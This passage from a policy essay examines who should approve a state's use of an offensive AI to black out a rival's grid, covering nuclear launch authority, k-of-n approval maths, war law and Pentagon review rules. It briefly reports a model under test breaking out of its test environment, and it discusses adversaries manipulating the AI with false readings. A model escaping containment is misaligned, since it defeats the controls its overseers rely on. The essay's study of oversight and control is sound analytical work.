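Feaver also described a "paradox of control", in which tighter restrictions give subordinates more reason to find workarounds that their senior commanders may not know about. Suppose state A's staff needed three signatures every time they refreshed a stolen password. Someone would soon store valid passwords next to the model, which would leave the system permanently armed. A strict approval rule is therefore safer if it covers only a few acts, and arming and activation are the obvious ones.

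### One elected leader

The American president has sole authority to order the use of nuclear weapons and needs nobody's agreement. The rule began as a way to stop the bombing. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) traces it to 10 August 1945, the day after the attack on Nagasaki. General George Marshall, the army chief of staff, wrote on a memo about a third bomb that it was not to be released over Japan "without express authority from the President".

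Harry Truman had not had that kind of control over the first two bombs. The order to drop them went out in July with the approval of Marshall and the secretary of war. It listed four target cities, and the air force was to use further bombs as soon as the project staff had them ready. Leslie Groves, the general who ran the bomb project, later called Truman's role "one of noninterference".

State A's leader could end up in much the same position. By the time anyone asks the leader for an order, engineers have spent years on the system and the intelligence chief is warning that the access may not last until Friday. The leader may do little more than let an existing plan go ahead. Sole authority matters more if the leader also decides, much earlier, whether anyone should prepare the attack.

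After the war Truman took custody away from the army as well. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave it to a civilian commission. Two years later Truman said he did not want "some dashing lieutenant colonel" deciding when to drop a bomb. Nuclear weapons had no locks at the time, so whoever had one could set it off. The National Security Council formally reserved the decision to use them for the president in September 1948.

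Truman's reasoning is still the best argument for a single elected leader. Everyone knows whose order counts, the military can't start a war by itself, and voters can remove the person responsible. Blair wanted major changes to the system, but in *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* he still considered it of "paramount importance" to keep launch authority out of military hands.

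The argument about voters is weaker for a secret blackout, because voters can't punish a leader for an attack they never hear about or one that the government blames on a storm.

The other objection is that everything depends on one person's judgement and health. After Ronald Reagan was shot in 1981, hospital staff threw away his clothes with his nuclear codes in a pocket, and the FBI recovered the codes from the rubbish. In 1974 the defence secretary, James Schlesinger, was so worried about Richard Nixon that he told officers to check any launch order with him or the secretary of state, though he had no legal power to block one. Greg Weaver, a former nuclear planner on the Joint Staff, told Knight-Boyle that he didn't much fear a president going mad on an ordinary day, but that there was little protection against one "being erratic in a war". A war or serious crisis is also when a leader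 would be most likely to consider a blackout.

Sole presidential authority was meant to stop rogue commanders from launching nuclear weapons. It does not guard against an unwise first strike by the president himself, which is what reformers now want to prevent, as the Council on Foreign Relations' *Who Can Start Nuclear War* points out.

### A commander with permission in advance

Dwight Eisenhower delegated some of the power to use nuclear weapons to military commanders. In the 1950s the United States had almost no early warning and no efficient way to send a launch order to its forces, so a surprise attack might have left commanders waiting for orders from a president who could not reach them. In April 1956 he allowed air defence forces to use nuclear weapons against bombers attacking American territory. In 1959 he approved instructions that let certain commanders respond to a major attack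 with nuclear weapons if they could not contact him or had no time to try.

John F. Kennedy kept the instructions, although his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, warned him in January 1961 that a subordinate facing "a substantial Russian military action" could start a nuclear war on his own initiative. Other standing orders, codenamed Furtherance, called for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the president died or disappeared during an attack. They had been in force for 11 years when Lyndon Johnson changed them in October 1968, after every adviser at the meeting told him to.

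Later presidents withdrew most of the remaining permissions. The last formal one, which covered the air defence of North America, seems to have ended in 1992, but some submarine crews kept the technical ability to launch without contact until 1997. Robert Kehler, a former head of US Strategic Command, told Knight-Boyle that officials had gradually recognised that "the risks outweighed the benefits". Better communications and missiles that could launch quickly had also made delegation less necessary.

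The Cold War case for delegation hardly applies to state A. Its leader can be reached by telephone within minutes, and A does not have to black out B's region before incoming missiles land. A's cyber commander knows the system better than any politician and would notice sooner if B's engineers were about to find the foothold. That is a reason to let the commander advise the leader and perhaps cancel an attack.

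Furtherance also shows how permission given in advance becomes outdated. Suppose A's leader tells the commander, "If B cuts our power, cut theirs." The order is sensible when it is given. Two years later, the power fails in A's capital, and the commander has an hour to decide whether B, another country or a fallen tree caused it. Whoever gives such an order should at least set an expiry date and say how sure the commander must be about who attacked.

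### Officials who certify the order

Betts and Waxman (2017), in *Safeguarding Nuclear Launch Procedures*, proposed a middle course. Before the military carried out a nuclear first strike, the secretary of defence would have to certify that the order came from the president, and the attorney general would have to certify that it was legal. Either could delegate this task. The requirement would not apply "under conditions of enemy attack", so it could not delay retaliation.

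Betts and Waxman were worried about two opposite failures. A president might order a strike without proper thought and the military might comply, or officers might refuse a valid order because they doubted it or objected morally. They thought the second failure would badly damage civilian control, even though it can sound like a good outcome. Their rule would give officers legal backing to refuse an uncertified order and less reason to hesitate over a certified one. The certificates would also make it harder for a hacker or a rogue aide to insert a false order.

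The attorney general's part could be demanding. In one version, which Blair described in Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Q&A*, the attorney general would certify that the attack was proportional and not indiscriminate, and that no alternative would be enough. Neither certificate covers whether the attack is wise, so State A's justice minister might honestly certify a blackout that was lawful but very foolish.

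Knight-Boyle has several objections to plans of this kind:

- Officials would argue about whether the country was under attack, and so about whether the rule applied.
- Unelected officials would in practice hold a veto over an elected president.
- A defence secretary whom the president appointed is unlikely to restrain him.
- If the second official were dead, out of reach or unwilling to agree, the country might be unable to respond to an attack.

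The first objection is much more serious in cyberspace. Foreign intruders are in a large country's networks on any given day, as Volt Typhoon was in American utilities. A leader who wanted to skip the certificates could nearly always claim to be under attack, so state A would do better without the exemption. The third objection applies fully to state A. The fourth mostly concerns retaliation against a nuclear attack, and A could meet it by naming deputies.

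*The Danger of Tampering with America's Nuclear Command and Control System* (2017), a reply to Betts and Waxman, defends the existing system, starting from its record of helping to deter nuclear use for more than seventy years. That record deserves some weight, but no president in that time is known to have ordered a reckless first strike, so nobody knows how the system would have handled one. According to Reif's *Senate Examines Launch Authority* (2017), the three witnesses at the 2017 Senate hearing also urged caution about changes. One of them, Feaver, thought the best reforms would give a president and his advisers more time.

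A larger group could share the decision. Jeffrey Bader and Jonathan Pollack suggested that the president, the vice president, the defence secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff might have to agree unanimously on a pre-emptive nuclear strike, according to Newser's *We Need to Curb President's Power to Launch Nuclear War*. The president can dismiss any of the other three except the vice president. Almost all nuclear-armed countries claim to have some kind of two-person rule, and many give an important role to a defence minister or the head of the general staff, according to War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake*.

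Members of a cabinet group know different things. State A's foreign minister might know that B is about to make a concession, and its energy minister might know that a power line from B supplies a hospital in a third country. But ministers usually owe their jobs to the leader, and each can assume that somebody else has checked the details. Each extra minister is also another person who could leak the plan, and A would lose its access if that happened.

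### A legislator, a judge or another country

A legislator or a judge would be harder for the leader to pressure. Reformers in the United States have usually wanted to involve the whole of Congress. In 1972, Senator William Fulbright tried to prohibit presidents from using nuclear forces unless Congress had declared war (Whitlark, 2019). A bill that Senator Ed Markey and Representative Ted Lieu reintroduced in January 2025 would require congressional approval for a nuclear first strike.

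But approving a war is different from approving a particular attack. Blair pointed out that a war can last for years, and that a president might make a terrible nuclear decision long after Congress authorised the fighting. For a legislator's consent to be meaningful in state A, the legislator has to see the attack's target, intended effect and period, and then agree to that attack.

A single legislator can keep a secret more easily than a full chamber, and one chosen by the opposition would have little reason to please the leader. But that person could be timid, or could refuse for party advantage. Giving a legislator a vote would also divide the decision between two branches of government. Feaver warned that nuclear reforms that reopen the old American dispute over war powers are "especially fraught", although he added that nobody has settled exactly how the branches share military decisions.

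Adding a judge would bring in someone who is hard to remove from office and practiced in asking whether evidence supports a claim. In a secret hearing, though, the judge would probably hear only from the officials who want to attack. Judges also have no special skill in predicting how B's government would respond. A judge is probably best used to decide whether the order complies with conditions already set by statute, such as a ban on attacks for commercial gain.

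The nearest thing to shared international authority over an attack was the Quebec Agreement of 1943, in which Britain and the United States promised not to use atomic weapons against anyone else "without each other's consent". The Atomic Energy Act ended it three years later. When American bombers arrived at British bases in 1950, Clement Attlee, the British prime minister, asked President Truman for a written promise of consultation, but Truman said only that it was his "desire" to keep him informed. Later agreements contained only conditional promises. A 1952 text on the bases promised a joint decision "in light of the circumstances prevailing at the time", and in 1962 the two countries told their NATO allies that they would consult them "if time permits".

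An outside body would have no loyalty to A's leader, and it might represent countries that share power lines with B. But A would have to tell it about the foothold, and one careless or hostile member could leak that to B. No international body is known to have such power over any country's cyberattacks, and nuclear history suggests that strong states won't grant it. A could more realistically promise to consult one trusted ally whose own grid is at risk, and a planned blackout leaves time to do so.

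### How much time a blackout order allows

Missiles from Russia could reach the United States in around 30 minutes, and missiles from submarines near the coast in perhaps half that. According to the Congressional Research Service, some analysts estimate that the other steps in a response would leave a president less than 10 minutes to decide. It notes that even people who want to limit the president's sole authority accept that there would be no time to seek approval during a nuclear attack. This deadline does not apply if the United States uses nuclear weapons first.

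A planned grid attack is much more like first use, because gaining access takes so long that a few more hours or days for approval will rarely matter. Someone might claim otherwise in three situations.

The first is a military raid that needs the lights out at a particular minute, as in Caracas. The approvers can agree to the whole plan the day before and let a commander choose the exact minute.

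A foothold that B is about to discover is a harder case. The approvers can also settle it in advance, but they might reasonably decide to give up the access. Losing that one option would harm State A far less than losing its defences.

B might also have attacked A's grid already. Cutting B's power in return would not restore A's, and waiting until morning would give investigators time to check who was responsible.

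The "always" half of Feaver's problem also matters less to state A. A nuclear arsenal deters rivals because they know about it and expect it to work. A secret foothold can't deter B, and if A reveals it, B's engineers will close it. A reputation for having footholds somewhere may deter rivals a little. The system might also fail for technical reasons even after a proper order, as AISI's test results suggest.

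The "never" half is harder to guarantee than it was for nuclear weapons, because changing one permission can activate state A's system and the model is easy to copy. An AI system can also do the work of many of the people a president would otherwise need to carry out a strike. In The Washington Times (2017), Feaver took comfort from the president's need for "lots of people cooperating with him", because their questions would slow a strike down.

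Knight-Boyle reluctantly concluded that sole authority may be the best available way to control nuclear weapons for as long as they exist. Much of her case rests on deterrence and the need to respond under attack, which matter little for a planned blackout. Truman's point about keeping the decision away from the military still applies. State A can respect it by requiring the leader's consent without making that consent enough on its own.

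### What k-of-n approval does to mistakes

Under k-of-n approval, at least k of n named people must consent before anyone can activate the AI. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* suggests this kind of multi-party authorisation for autonomous weapons, along with a limit on how much autonomous force any one person can command. It doesn't discuss how many people should be involved in the authorisation.

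Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, worked out the mathematics for committees that accept or reject business projects. If each member approves a proposal with probability *p*, independently of the others, the committee approves it with probability

$$P = \sum_{j=k}^{n} \binom{n}{j} p^{j} (1-p)^{n-j}$$

Suppose each person errs 10% of the time in either direction. Then *p* is 0.1 for an attack that should not happen and 0.9 for one that should. Under a 2-of-3 rule, exactly two people approve a bad attack 2.7% of the time (3 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9) and all three approve it 0.1% of the time, for a total of 2.8%. These figures assume that people decide independently. In the last two columns of the table, everyone instead copies the leader half the time.

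| Rule | Wrongful activation | Wrongful refusal | Wrongful activation, copying | Wrongful refusal, copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One decider | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2-of-3 | 2.8% | 2.8% | 6.4% | 6.4% |
| 3-of-3 | 0.1% | 27.1% | 5.1% | 18.6% |
| 3-of-5 | 0.9% | 0.9% | 5.4% | 5.4% |
| 4-of-5 | 0.05% | 8.1% | 5.0% | 9.1% |
| 5-of-5 | 0.001% | 41.0% | 5.0% | 25.5% |

The 10% is an illustration, as nobody has measured how often leaders are wrong about such attacks. If the deciders judge independently, moving from one decider to 2-of-3 reduces both kinds of mistake. Moving to 3-of-3 almost eliminates wrongful activation, but the group then refuses more than a quarter of the attacks it should approve.

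The better rule depends on how bad each kind of mistake is and on how many proposals are unjustified. If officials propose 100 attacks and only 10 are justified, one decider would approve 9 of the justified attacks and 9 of the 90 others, so half of the approved attacks would be wrong. That share falls to about a fifth if two of three deciders must approve, and to about 1% if all three must.

Sah and Stiglitz showed that a simple majority is best when people are equally likely to err in either direction and an average proposal breaks even. The more the bad proposals outweigh the good ones, the more agreement the group should require. With three people and 10% errors, unanimity becomes better than a simple majority once the total potential harm from bad proposals is more than nine times the total potential benefit from good ones. The example has nine bad proposals for each good one, so unanimity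 is better if a wrongful blackout is even slightly worse than a missed opportunity. With five people, requiring four to agree becomes better than a simple majority above the same ratio of nine, but requiring all five is best only above a ratio of 729.

If each of five people had a complete working copy of the system, any one of them could start the attack, whatever the official rule required. The rule would in effect be 1-of-5, and by the same calculation the chance of a wrongful activation would be 41%.

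Sah and Stiglitz assumed that all the members want the same thing and differ only in their judgement. That assumption fails if a faction wants the attack for its own ends. The faction must win over *k* of the *n* members to launch it, while anyone who wants to block an attack needs *n* − *k* + 1. Under a 4-of-5 rule, a plotter needs four members, and a foreign spy service that wants to paralyse the system needs only two.

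### When everyone follows the leader

The copying columns are more realistic for a cabinet whose members owe their jobs to one person. Half the time, members copy the leader, and the group makes a wrongful activation 10% of the time, as the leader would alone. The other half, they decide independently, which lowers the rate to 2.8% for 2-of-3. The average for 2-of-3 is therefore 6.4%. No choice of *k* can bring the average below 5%, because copying the leader's mistakes contributes that much by itself.

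This version assumes that everyone defers at the same moment. If the other four officials instead each decided separately whether to copy the leader, and each did so half the time, a simple majority would still wrongly activate the AI 7.6% of the time. Requiring unanimity would reduce that to 0.9%, because one independent person is enough to stop the attack. Dietrich and Spiekermann's *Jury Theorems* gives the corresponding result for very large groups that decide by majority. If members are right 90% of the time on their own, the group is no longer almost infallible once each member follows an opinion leader more than about 44% of the time.

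People can also make the same mistake without deferring to anyone. Dietrich and Spiekermann point out that any common cause of people's votes can make those votes depend on each other. In their example, an innocent defendant looks exactly like the murderer filmed by a security camera. Every juror sees the same film, so adding jurors doesn't help.

In state A, the equivalent of the film would be the technical director's test report. If the report wrongly predicts that the blackout will stay within one region, five careful officials may all approve an attack that blacks out three. Passing the order up a chain of command has a similar weakness. Requiring five approvals in sequence is formally as strict as requiring a committee of five to be unanimous, but the fourth official sees three signatures already on the order and may take them as a reason to stop checking.

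### State A's five officials

State A's present rule gives the whole legal decision to the head of government, so the first row of the table shows its results at a 10% error rate. Requiring any four of the five officials to agree would lower wrongful activation to 0.05% and wrongful refusal to 8.1%, but it would also let the other four attack over the leader's objection. If the leader had to be one of the four, wrongful activation would be about 0.04% and wrongful refusal about 15%.

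Those figures are valid only if the five people are independent, and they aren't. The head of government can probably dismiss the other four, and the cyber commander may also report to the defence minister. The technical director and the intelligence chief have spent years on the project and supply most of the facts about it. They can already block an attack in practice by withholding the model or the access, so giving them a vote adds little. They should give evidence and leave the decision to people with less at stake.

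One alternative is to require the leader and at least two of three others. With independent judgement, that gives 0.28% wrongful activations and 12.5% wrongful refusals. Much depends on who the three are:

- If two are ministers who always follow the leader, their votes are enough. Wrongful activation returns to 10%, and the third person might as well stay at home.
- If only one is such a minister, and the other two judge independently, wrongful activation is 1.9% and wrongful refusal 10.9%.

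The leader should therefore not be able to appoint or dismiss enough of the approvers to reach the required number. In state A, the defence minister could sit with a legislator chosen by the opposition and a retired judge serving a fixed term. The legislator and the judge would need their own engineers, with permission to test the system on a replica of B's grid without going through the technical director. They would also need to hear directly from the foreign ministry. Without these separate sources, they would be voting on the same report as everyone else.

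A leader who needs other officials' approval may be able to get it by dismissing those who refuse. In October 1973 Nixon's attorney general and deputy attorney general both left office rather than dismiss the prosecutor who was investigating Watergate, and the next official in line dismissed him that same evening. A leader who wanted a blackout could likewise replace justice ministers until one approved it. State A could prevent this by refusing to count the signature of anyone who took office after the request for approval. Each approver would need a deputy in case of illness or death, and the body that chose the approver should also choose the deputy. Otherwise the leader could pick a compliant deputy and wait for the approver to fall ill.

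## Legal and technical review before activation

Before state A's approvers vote on a blackout, lawyers have to tell them whether it would be legal, and engineers whether the system works. Officials tend to call all of this "the review", but Wood and Hamilton (2026) point out in *Winning by the Rules* that the word covers several distinct processes at the Pentagon. Anyone who confuses them may wrongly believe that an attack has been approved.

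Approving a type of weapon means deciding that somebody could use it lawfully. Approving a system for service means deciding that a particular version works well enough to give to a unit. Approving a use means deciding that the unit may attack a certain target at a certain time. An army rifle has normally passed a legal review and the army's tests, but a soldier who shoots a prisoner with it still commits a war crime.

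Approval of the system is easier to mistake for approval of the attack with a single-purpose offensive AI, because its target data are part of the system. An engineer who signs off the build in spring has also looked at a list of B's substations. In autumn the cyber commander can tell the leader that the system is "approved", and the leader may think this means the attack has been approved.

### When a power grid is a lawful target

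The law of armed conflict governs attacks during a war. If A and B are at peace, the review starts with the UN Charter, which forbids the use of force except in self-defence or with the Security Council's authorisation. Many governments judge a cyber operation by its scale and effects, so a 48-hour regional blackout would probably count as force if it killed people or wrecked equipment. Even a milder one would probably be an unlawful intervention if A meant to coerce B's government. A blackout meant as a warning in a trade dispute would therefore fail legal review before the reviewers considered its targets.

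Suppose instead that A and B are already at war. The main tests are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States never ratified it but accepts much the same basic rules on targeting.

An object is a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying or disabling it would bring a definite military advantage at that time. A grid doesn't qualify as a whole just because an army draws power from it. If one substation in B's region feeds an air defence headquarters and a rail yard that moves troops, while six others feed homes, shops and a dairy, only the first is a plausible target. If planners are unsure whether a normally civilian object has a military use, the Protocol requires them to presume that it doesn't.

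Military advantage is easy to overestimate. Bases often have better backup power than the towns around them, and if the headquarters has generators and a week's fuel, a 48-hour blackout won't switch off its radars. Public anger at B's government doesn't count as a military advantage, though it may be what A's leader really wants.

The next test is proportionality. An attack is unlawful if the civilian deaths, injuries and damage that planners should expect would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate. For the blackout, planners would have to consider at least these:

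- Hospitals usually have generators, but generators sometimes fail to start, and fuel deliveries are harder when traffic lights and petrol pumps are off. Patients on ventilators at home may have only a few hours of battery.
- Water towers keep the taps running for a while. Once the pumps have been off for long enough, pressure falls and dirty water can seep into the pipes. Sewage pumps stop as well.
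- Power failures spread. In September 2003 faults on lines from Switzerland led to a blackout across almost all of mainland Italy.

Iraq is the usual example of how losing power can endanger a water supply. After coalition aircraft disabled most of the country's generating capacity in 1991, treatment plants stopped working and waterborne disease spread. That outage lasted far longer than the 48 hours in state A's plan, so it is more useful for judging what could happen if the power doesn't come back on schedule, for example because the attack has damaged large transformers, which can take more than a year to replace.

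The chance that an attack spreads can matter more than its most likely outcome. Suppose A's planners expect 4 deaths if the blackout stays in one region and 60 if it reaches two more, and they estimate a 10% chance that it spreads. The expected toll is 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 60 = 9.6 deaths, more than twice the toll if the attack goes to plan. A legal opinion that considered only the most likely outcome would therefore leave out most of the expected harm. The Protocol doesn't prescribe this calculation, and states disagree about how far down a chain of consequences planners must look.

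Planners must also take precautions, which means doing everything feasible to verify the target, choosing the method that does least harm to civilians, and cancelling or suspending the attack if it turns out to be unlawful. State A's order probably fails on the choice of method. If cutting one feeder line to the headquarters for six hours gives A the same advantage as a two-day regional blackout, A must choose the feeder. The Protocol also requires an effective warning to civilians "unless circumstances do not permit", and a secret attack through a foothold that B could close would test the limits of that exception. A can meet the duty to cancel only if someone is watching the system and can still stop it.

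Some objects have extra protection. A may not attack a hospital's own electrical system or disable drinking water supplies in order to deny people water. Nuclear power stations are a special worry because they need electricity to cool their fuel. This normally comes from the grid, and in an emergency from diesel generators. A's lawyers should insist that the order exclude any line that supplies a nuclear station.

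State A's lawyers might try to avoid most of these rules by arguing that switching off the power isn't an "attack", which the Protocol defines as an act of violence. Israel took a position close to this in 2020, when a senior government lawyer said that loss of function doesn't count without expected physical damage. France had said in 2019 that disabling a system counts, even temporarily. The narrow reading is hard to apply to a blackout across a whole region, where planners can foresee that some patients will die, so State A would be wise to treat the blackout as an attack.

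The operation would probably be lawful if it took place during a war, targeted only the supply to one military site, and lasted no longer than the military purpose required. The order that A's leader is considering is much broader and would be hard to defend.

### A UN norm with a loophole, and four arrest warrants

In 2015 a UN group of experts from 20 governments agreed that a state should not conduct or knowingly support cyber activity that intentionally damages critical infrastructure, or stops it serving the public, "contrary to its obligations under international law". The General Assembly called on all states to be guided by this norm, but it is voluntary. The quoted phrase also weakens the norm by limiting it to activity that international law already forbids. The norm arguably doesn't cover a foothold like Volt Typhoon's, which nobody has used to damage anything.

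The norm still has some use inside state A, whose foreign minister can point out that A has probably endorsed it and that B will quote it soon after the attack.

The International Criminal Court's warrants over Ukraine are a more serious deterrent, because they name people. In March 2024 its judges issued warrants for Sergei Kobylash, who commanded Russia's long-range bombers, and Viktor Sokolov, who commanded its Black Sea Fleet. In June they added Sergei Shoigu, the former defence minister, and Valery Gerasimov, the chief of the general staff. All four warrants concern missile strikes on Ukraine's electricity system between October 2022 and March 2023. The judges found reasonable grounds to believe that the strikes had hit civilian objects, and that the expected civilian harm was clearly excessive for any installations that might have been military objectives.

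The army's use of a power station is therefore not a complete defence for attacking it. The warrants also named the commanders of the forces and their superiors, so A's cyber commander and defence minister would each have reason to want a written legal opinion.

The significance of this is limited. A warrant isn't a conviction, and none of the four men is in custody. The strikes involved missiles over a whole winter, and the court has never tried anyone for a blackout caused by hacking, although its prosecutor, Karim Khan, wrote in 2023 that cyber operations could amount to war crimes. Prosecutors would also have to prove who ordered the attack, which would be harder if the attack was designed to be deniable.

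### What a weapons review can and can't settle

Article 36 of the Protocol requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States isn't bound by the article, but a similar review has been its policy since 1974, and Wood and Hamilton note that a Pentagon directive on acquisition now requires it.

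Reviewers ask whether a weapon is unlawful by design, for instance because nobody can aim it at a particular military objective or limit its effects. The NotPetya malware of 2017 could well fail this test, because it entered through Ukrainian accounting software and then spread by itself to companies around the world. State A's system would probably pass, because its operators can direct it at one substation, but passing would not make the regional blackout lawful.

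The article has no enforcement mechanism. States review their own weapons and don't have to publish the results, and many aren't known to carry out reviews at all. The article also leaves open how much a weapon must change before it counts as "new", which is a problem for machine learning. Wood and Hamilton warn that a small change to a model's data or training can significantly alter its behaviour in ways that are hard to trace. If A's technical director retrains the model in March, a legal opinion from January describes a different system. The opinion should therefore lapse when anyone retrains the model or replaces its tools.

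### Directive 3000.09 leaves cyber systems out

The best-known rule for approving an autonomous weapon for service is the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which revised a 2012 policy. The directive sets out when a system needs an extra review by senior officials. Many people inside and outside the Pentagon believe it bans certain weapons, which Lawfare called a misperception.

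An autonomous weapon, in the directive's sense, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator once someone has activated it. Senior officials must approve such a weapon twice:

| When | Who must approve |
|---|---|
| Before formal development | The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff |
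| Before fielding | The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment, and the vice chairman |

An approved weapon may have to go through both reviews again if its algorithms, missions, operating environment, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change substantially. Exemptions apply to semi-autonomous weapons, systems that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, and some supervised systems that defend bases, ships and vehicles against objects such as incoming missiles.

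The directive doesn't cover an AI that attacks a power grid through its computers. The first exclusion in its applicability section is "Autonomous or semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities". Software that picks out a substation and opens its breakers therefore doesn't need the six signatures, three at each stage, that the directive requires for a drone that picks out the same substation and bombs it.

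Other rules can still require a law-of-war review of the excluded software. A US Air Force instruction of 2011, for example, required one for cyber capabilities as well as weapons. The Pentagon may also have classified procedures for testing cyber tools, but the public can't check whether any of them requires senior officials to approve an AI that chooses its own steps.

Even if the exclusion were deleted, a lawyer for Cyber Command could argue that a blackout is exempt from senior review because it is non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment. The argument would be weak, since patients can die in a blackout, but the directive's wording leaves room for it.

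Critics have mostly focused on parts of the text other than the cyber exclusion. Its central rule requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that the Pentagon had never made clear what level is appropriate or who decides. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, called for an update to the definitions. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that a revision will matter only if it updates the meaning of "autonomous weapon system", which people still associate with drones and other hardware. That complaint is fair, but a better definition won't cover state A's system while the cyber exclusion remains.

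The directive would suit such a system fairly well if it applied. Designers must show that a weapon works in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must finish its task within the time and area the commander intended, or else stop or ask an operator for input. Operators need clear procedures for switching it off. With the limits specified as one region and 48 hours, these are most of the technical requirements that A's approvers ought to set.

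A full senior review, in which three American officials agree to field an AI for attacking grids, would approve only the system. Somebody else would still have to decide whether to use it against B. The rules for that decision may be loosening. In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its doctrine for choosing targets, and the new text anticipates a move from systems in which a human initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, also includes the Pentagon's reply that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. The doctrine is describing a possible future, but if commanders applied that approach to state A's system, human monitoring might begin only after the software had started the blackout.

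### The rewrite that was due in September

On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the defence secretary to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and review it every year. The order is in the White House's *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026), also known as NSPM-11. The deadline was 3 September. Wood and Hamilton still described the two-stage review as current policy on 23 September, and no report of a new version had appeared by 4 December.

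The Pentagon may have missed the deadline, or finished the text without publishing it. Outsiders can't tell what the update changes or whether it keeps the cyber exclusion. NSPM-11 also ordered a classified annex and, by early October, standard methods for testing AI in national security work. Either could contain rules for cyber systems.

Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, objected in a letter to Hegseth a week after the order (Senator Gallego's office, 2026). He warned that weaker safeguards could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. He also warned that an enemy could manipulate a hastily fielded system into causing an incident on an ally's territory, so that the ally would withdraw American access to its bases. He doubted that anyone could analyse these risks properly in 90 days, and he asked six questions, including how the Pentagon was balancing speed against the risk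 of deliberate manipulation.

His letter is about physical weapons, but its point about manipulation also applies here. If B's engineers find the foothold, they could leave it open and feed the AI false readings. The AI might then black out a hospital district while recording the target as an army depot, and B could publicize the result.

Hegseth argues for speed because rivals won't wait. In a January speech at SpaceX, he complained of staffing and committee cycles that take months or years, and said the risks of "moving too slowly outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment". In NSPM-11, Trump likewise blamed earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy", although he also required testing and wanted systems to be reliable and controllable.

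Wood and Hamilton go further and argue that testing a model can take longer than building its successor, so a slow review may approve a model that the unit has already replaced. They propose starting earlier, by placing legal and operational advisers inside defence firms while the work is going on. The advisers could not stop a project and would give advice at the company's discretion. This would help state A's engineers find legal problems early, but an adviser who has spent two years with a team shouldn't also write the final opinion on its work.

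A Pentagon memo of 28 September sets out faster approval, but only for weapons that shoot down drones. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, lawyers should finish their reviews within 10 days of receiving the information they need, commanders should weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of use, and anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation. This speed makes sense for a base that drones may attack next week, but a planned blackout is less urgent because A chooses the date. A does need quick reviews of small changes, such as a new set of stolen passwords. Its lawyers could agree in advance which changes need only an automatic retest and which need a new opinion.

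The Pentagon has trouble following even its existing guidance. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, surveyed officials on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, and KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reported the results. Six officials had identified risks in operational use, four said their project's requirements didn't match the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI, and three didn't know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system after deployment. Some projects were at an early stage, which may excuse part of this. The office that helps teach the principles had filled three of its ten posts.

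### Two certificates and a notice to committees

The August 2026 proposal in Just Security comes closer to state A's problem, since it concerns AI systems that conduct cyber operations with little human input. It was a response to the new American programme under which private companies may hack foreign criminal groups, so it doesn't address a military attack on a grid. Its approval process has three steps:

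1. Engineers test the AI system in a realistic and highly secure cyber range. Security matters because a model under test may break out, as OpenAI's did in the summer.
2. Senior officials certify that the system is fit to operate, and political leaders certify that it is appropriate to use it in the programme. The certificates stay private.
3. The government notifies the congressional committees for defence, intelligence, justice, homeland security and foreign affairs of each decision, with the reasons for it.

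The proposal also calls for live monitoring, a means of shutting the system down, tamper-proof logs and a narrower set of targets.

Dividing the certificates puts each question to someone who can answer it. An engineer has the expertise to judge whether the software confuses two substations, but deciding whether a blackout is worth a wider war is a minister's responsibility. If something goes wrong, investigators can also see which judgement failed.

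Committees would receive notice of refusals as well as approvals. Suppose A's intelligence chief asks for certification three times in a year and the engineers refuse each time. A legislator who knows about those refusals will judge a fourth, successful request differently.

The proposal's certificates cover a system's entry into a programme, after which the same system could attack many targets. For a grid attack, State A would therefore need a further certificate for each use, naming the substations, the duration, the expected civilian harm and the exact version of the software. The proposal also doesn't say how independent the senior officials who certify a system should be from the people who built it.

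### What a replica of the grid can prove

The lawyers' casualty estimates, like the approvers' votes, will rest on the engineers' tests on a replica of B's grid. A replica is good at exposing faults. If the AI strays into a hospital's network during a test, A discovers the fault without harming anyone in B. Engineers can check whether the stop command works, whether the AI avoids the targets on its forbidden list, and what it does when a password fails. They can also repeat the test far more often than with a human team.

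A few clean runs prove little, so the test has to be repeated many times. If the system completes 30 runs without leaving its region, the true rate of straying on that replica could still be as high as 9.5%, at 95% confidence. It takes about 300 clean runs to lower that limit to 1%. Neither figure accounts for errors in the replica. If A's spies missed a power line that connects two regions, the simulated blackout will stop at the border in every run, even though a real one could spread across it.

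Attackers have made this kind of mistake even with access to the real network. In December 2016, hackers who had studied the network cut power to part of Kyiv for about an hour. Joe Slowik, then an analyst at Dragos, concluded in 2019 that they had also meant to disable protective devices, which could have led to lasting damage when engineers restored the power, but that errors in their code had prevented this. An error by State A could just as easily increase the damage, turning two days without power into two months.

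Even a grid's own operators can't foresee every failure. Spain and Portugal lost power within seconds on 28 April 2025, and European investigators described the cascade of excessive voltages that caused the blackout as the first of its kind. Those operators had live data and legal access to their own equipment, whereas A would be working from stolen diagrams of uncertain age.

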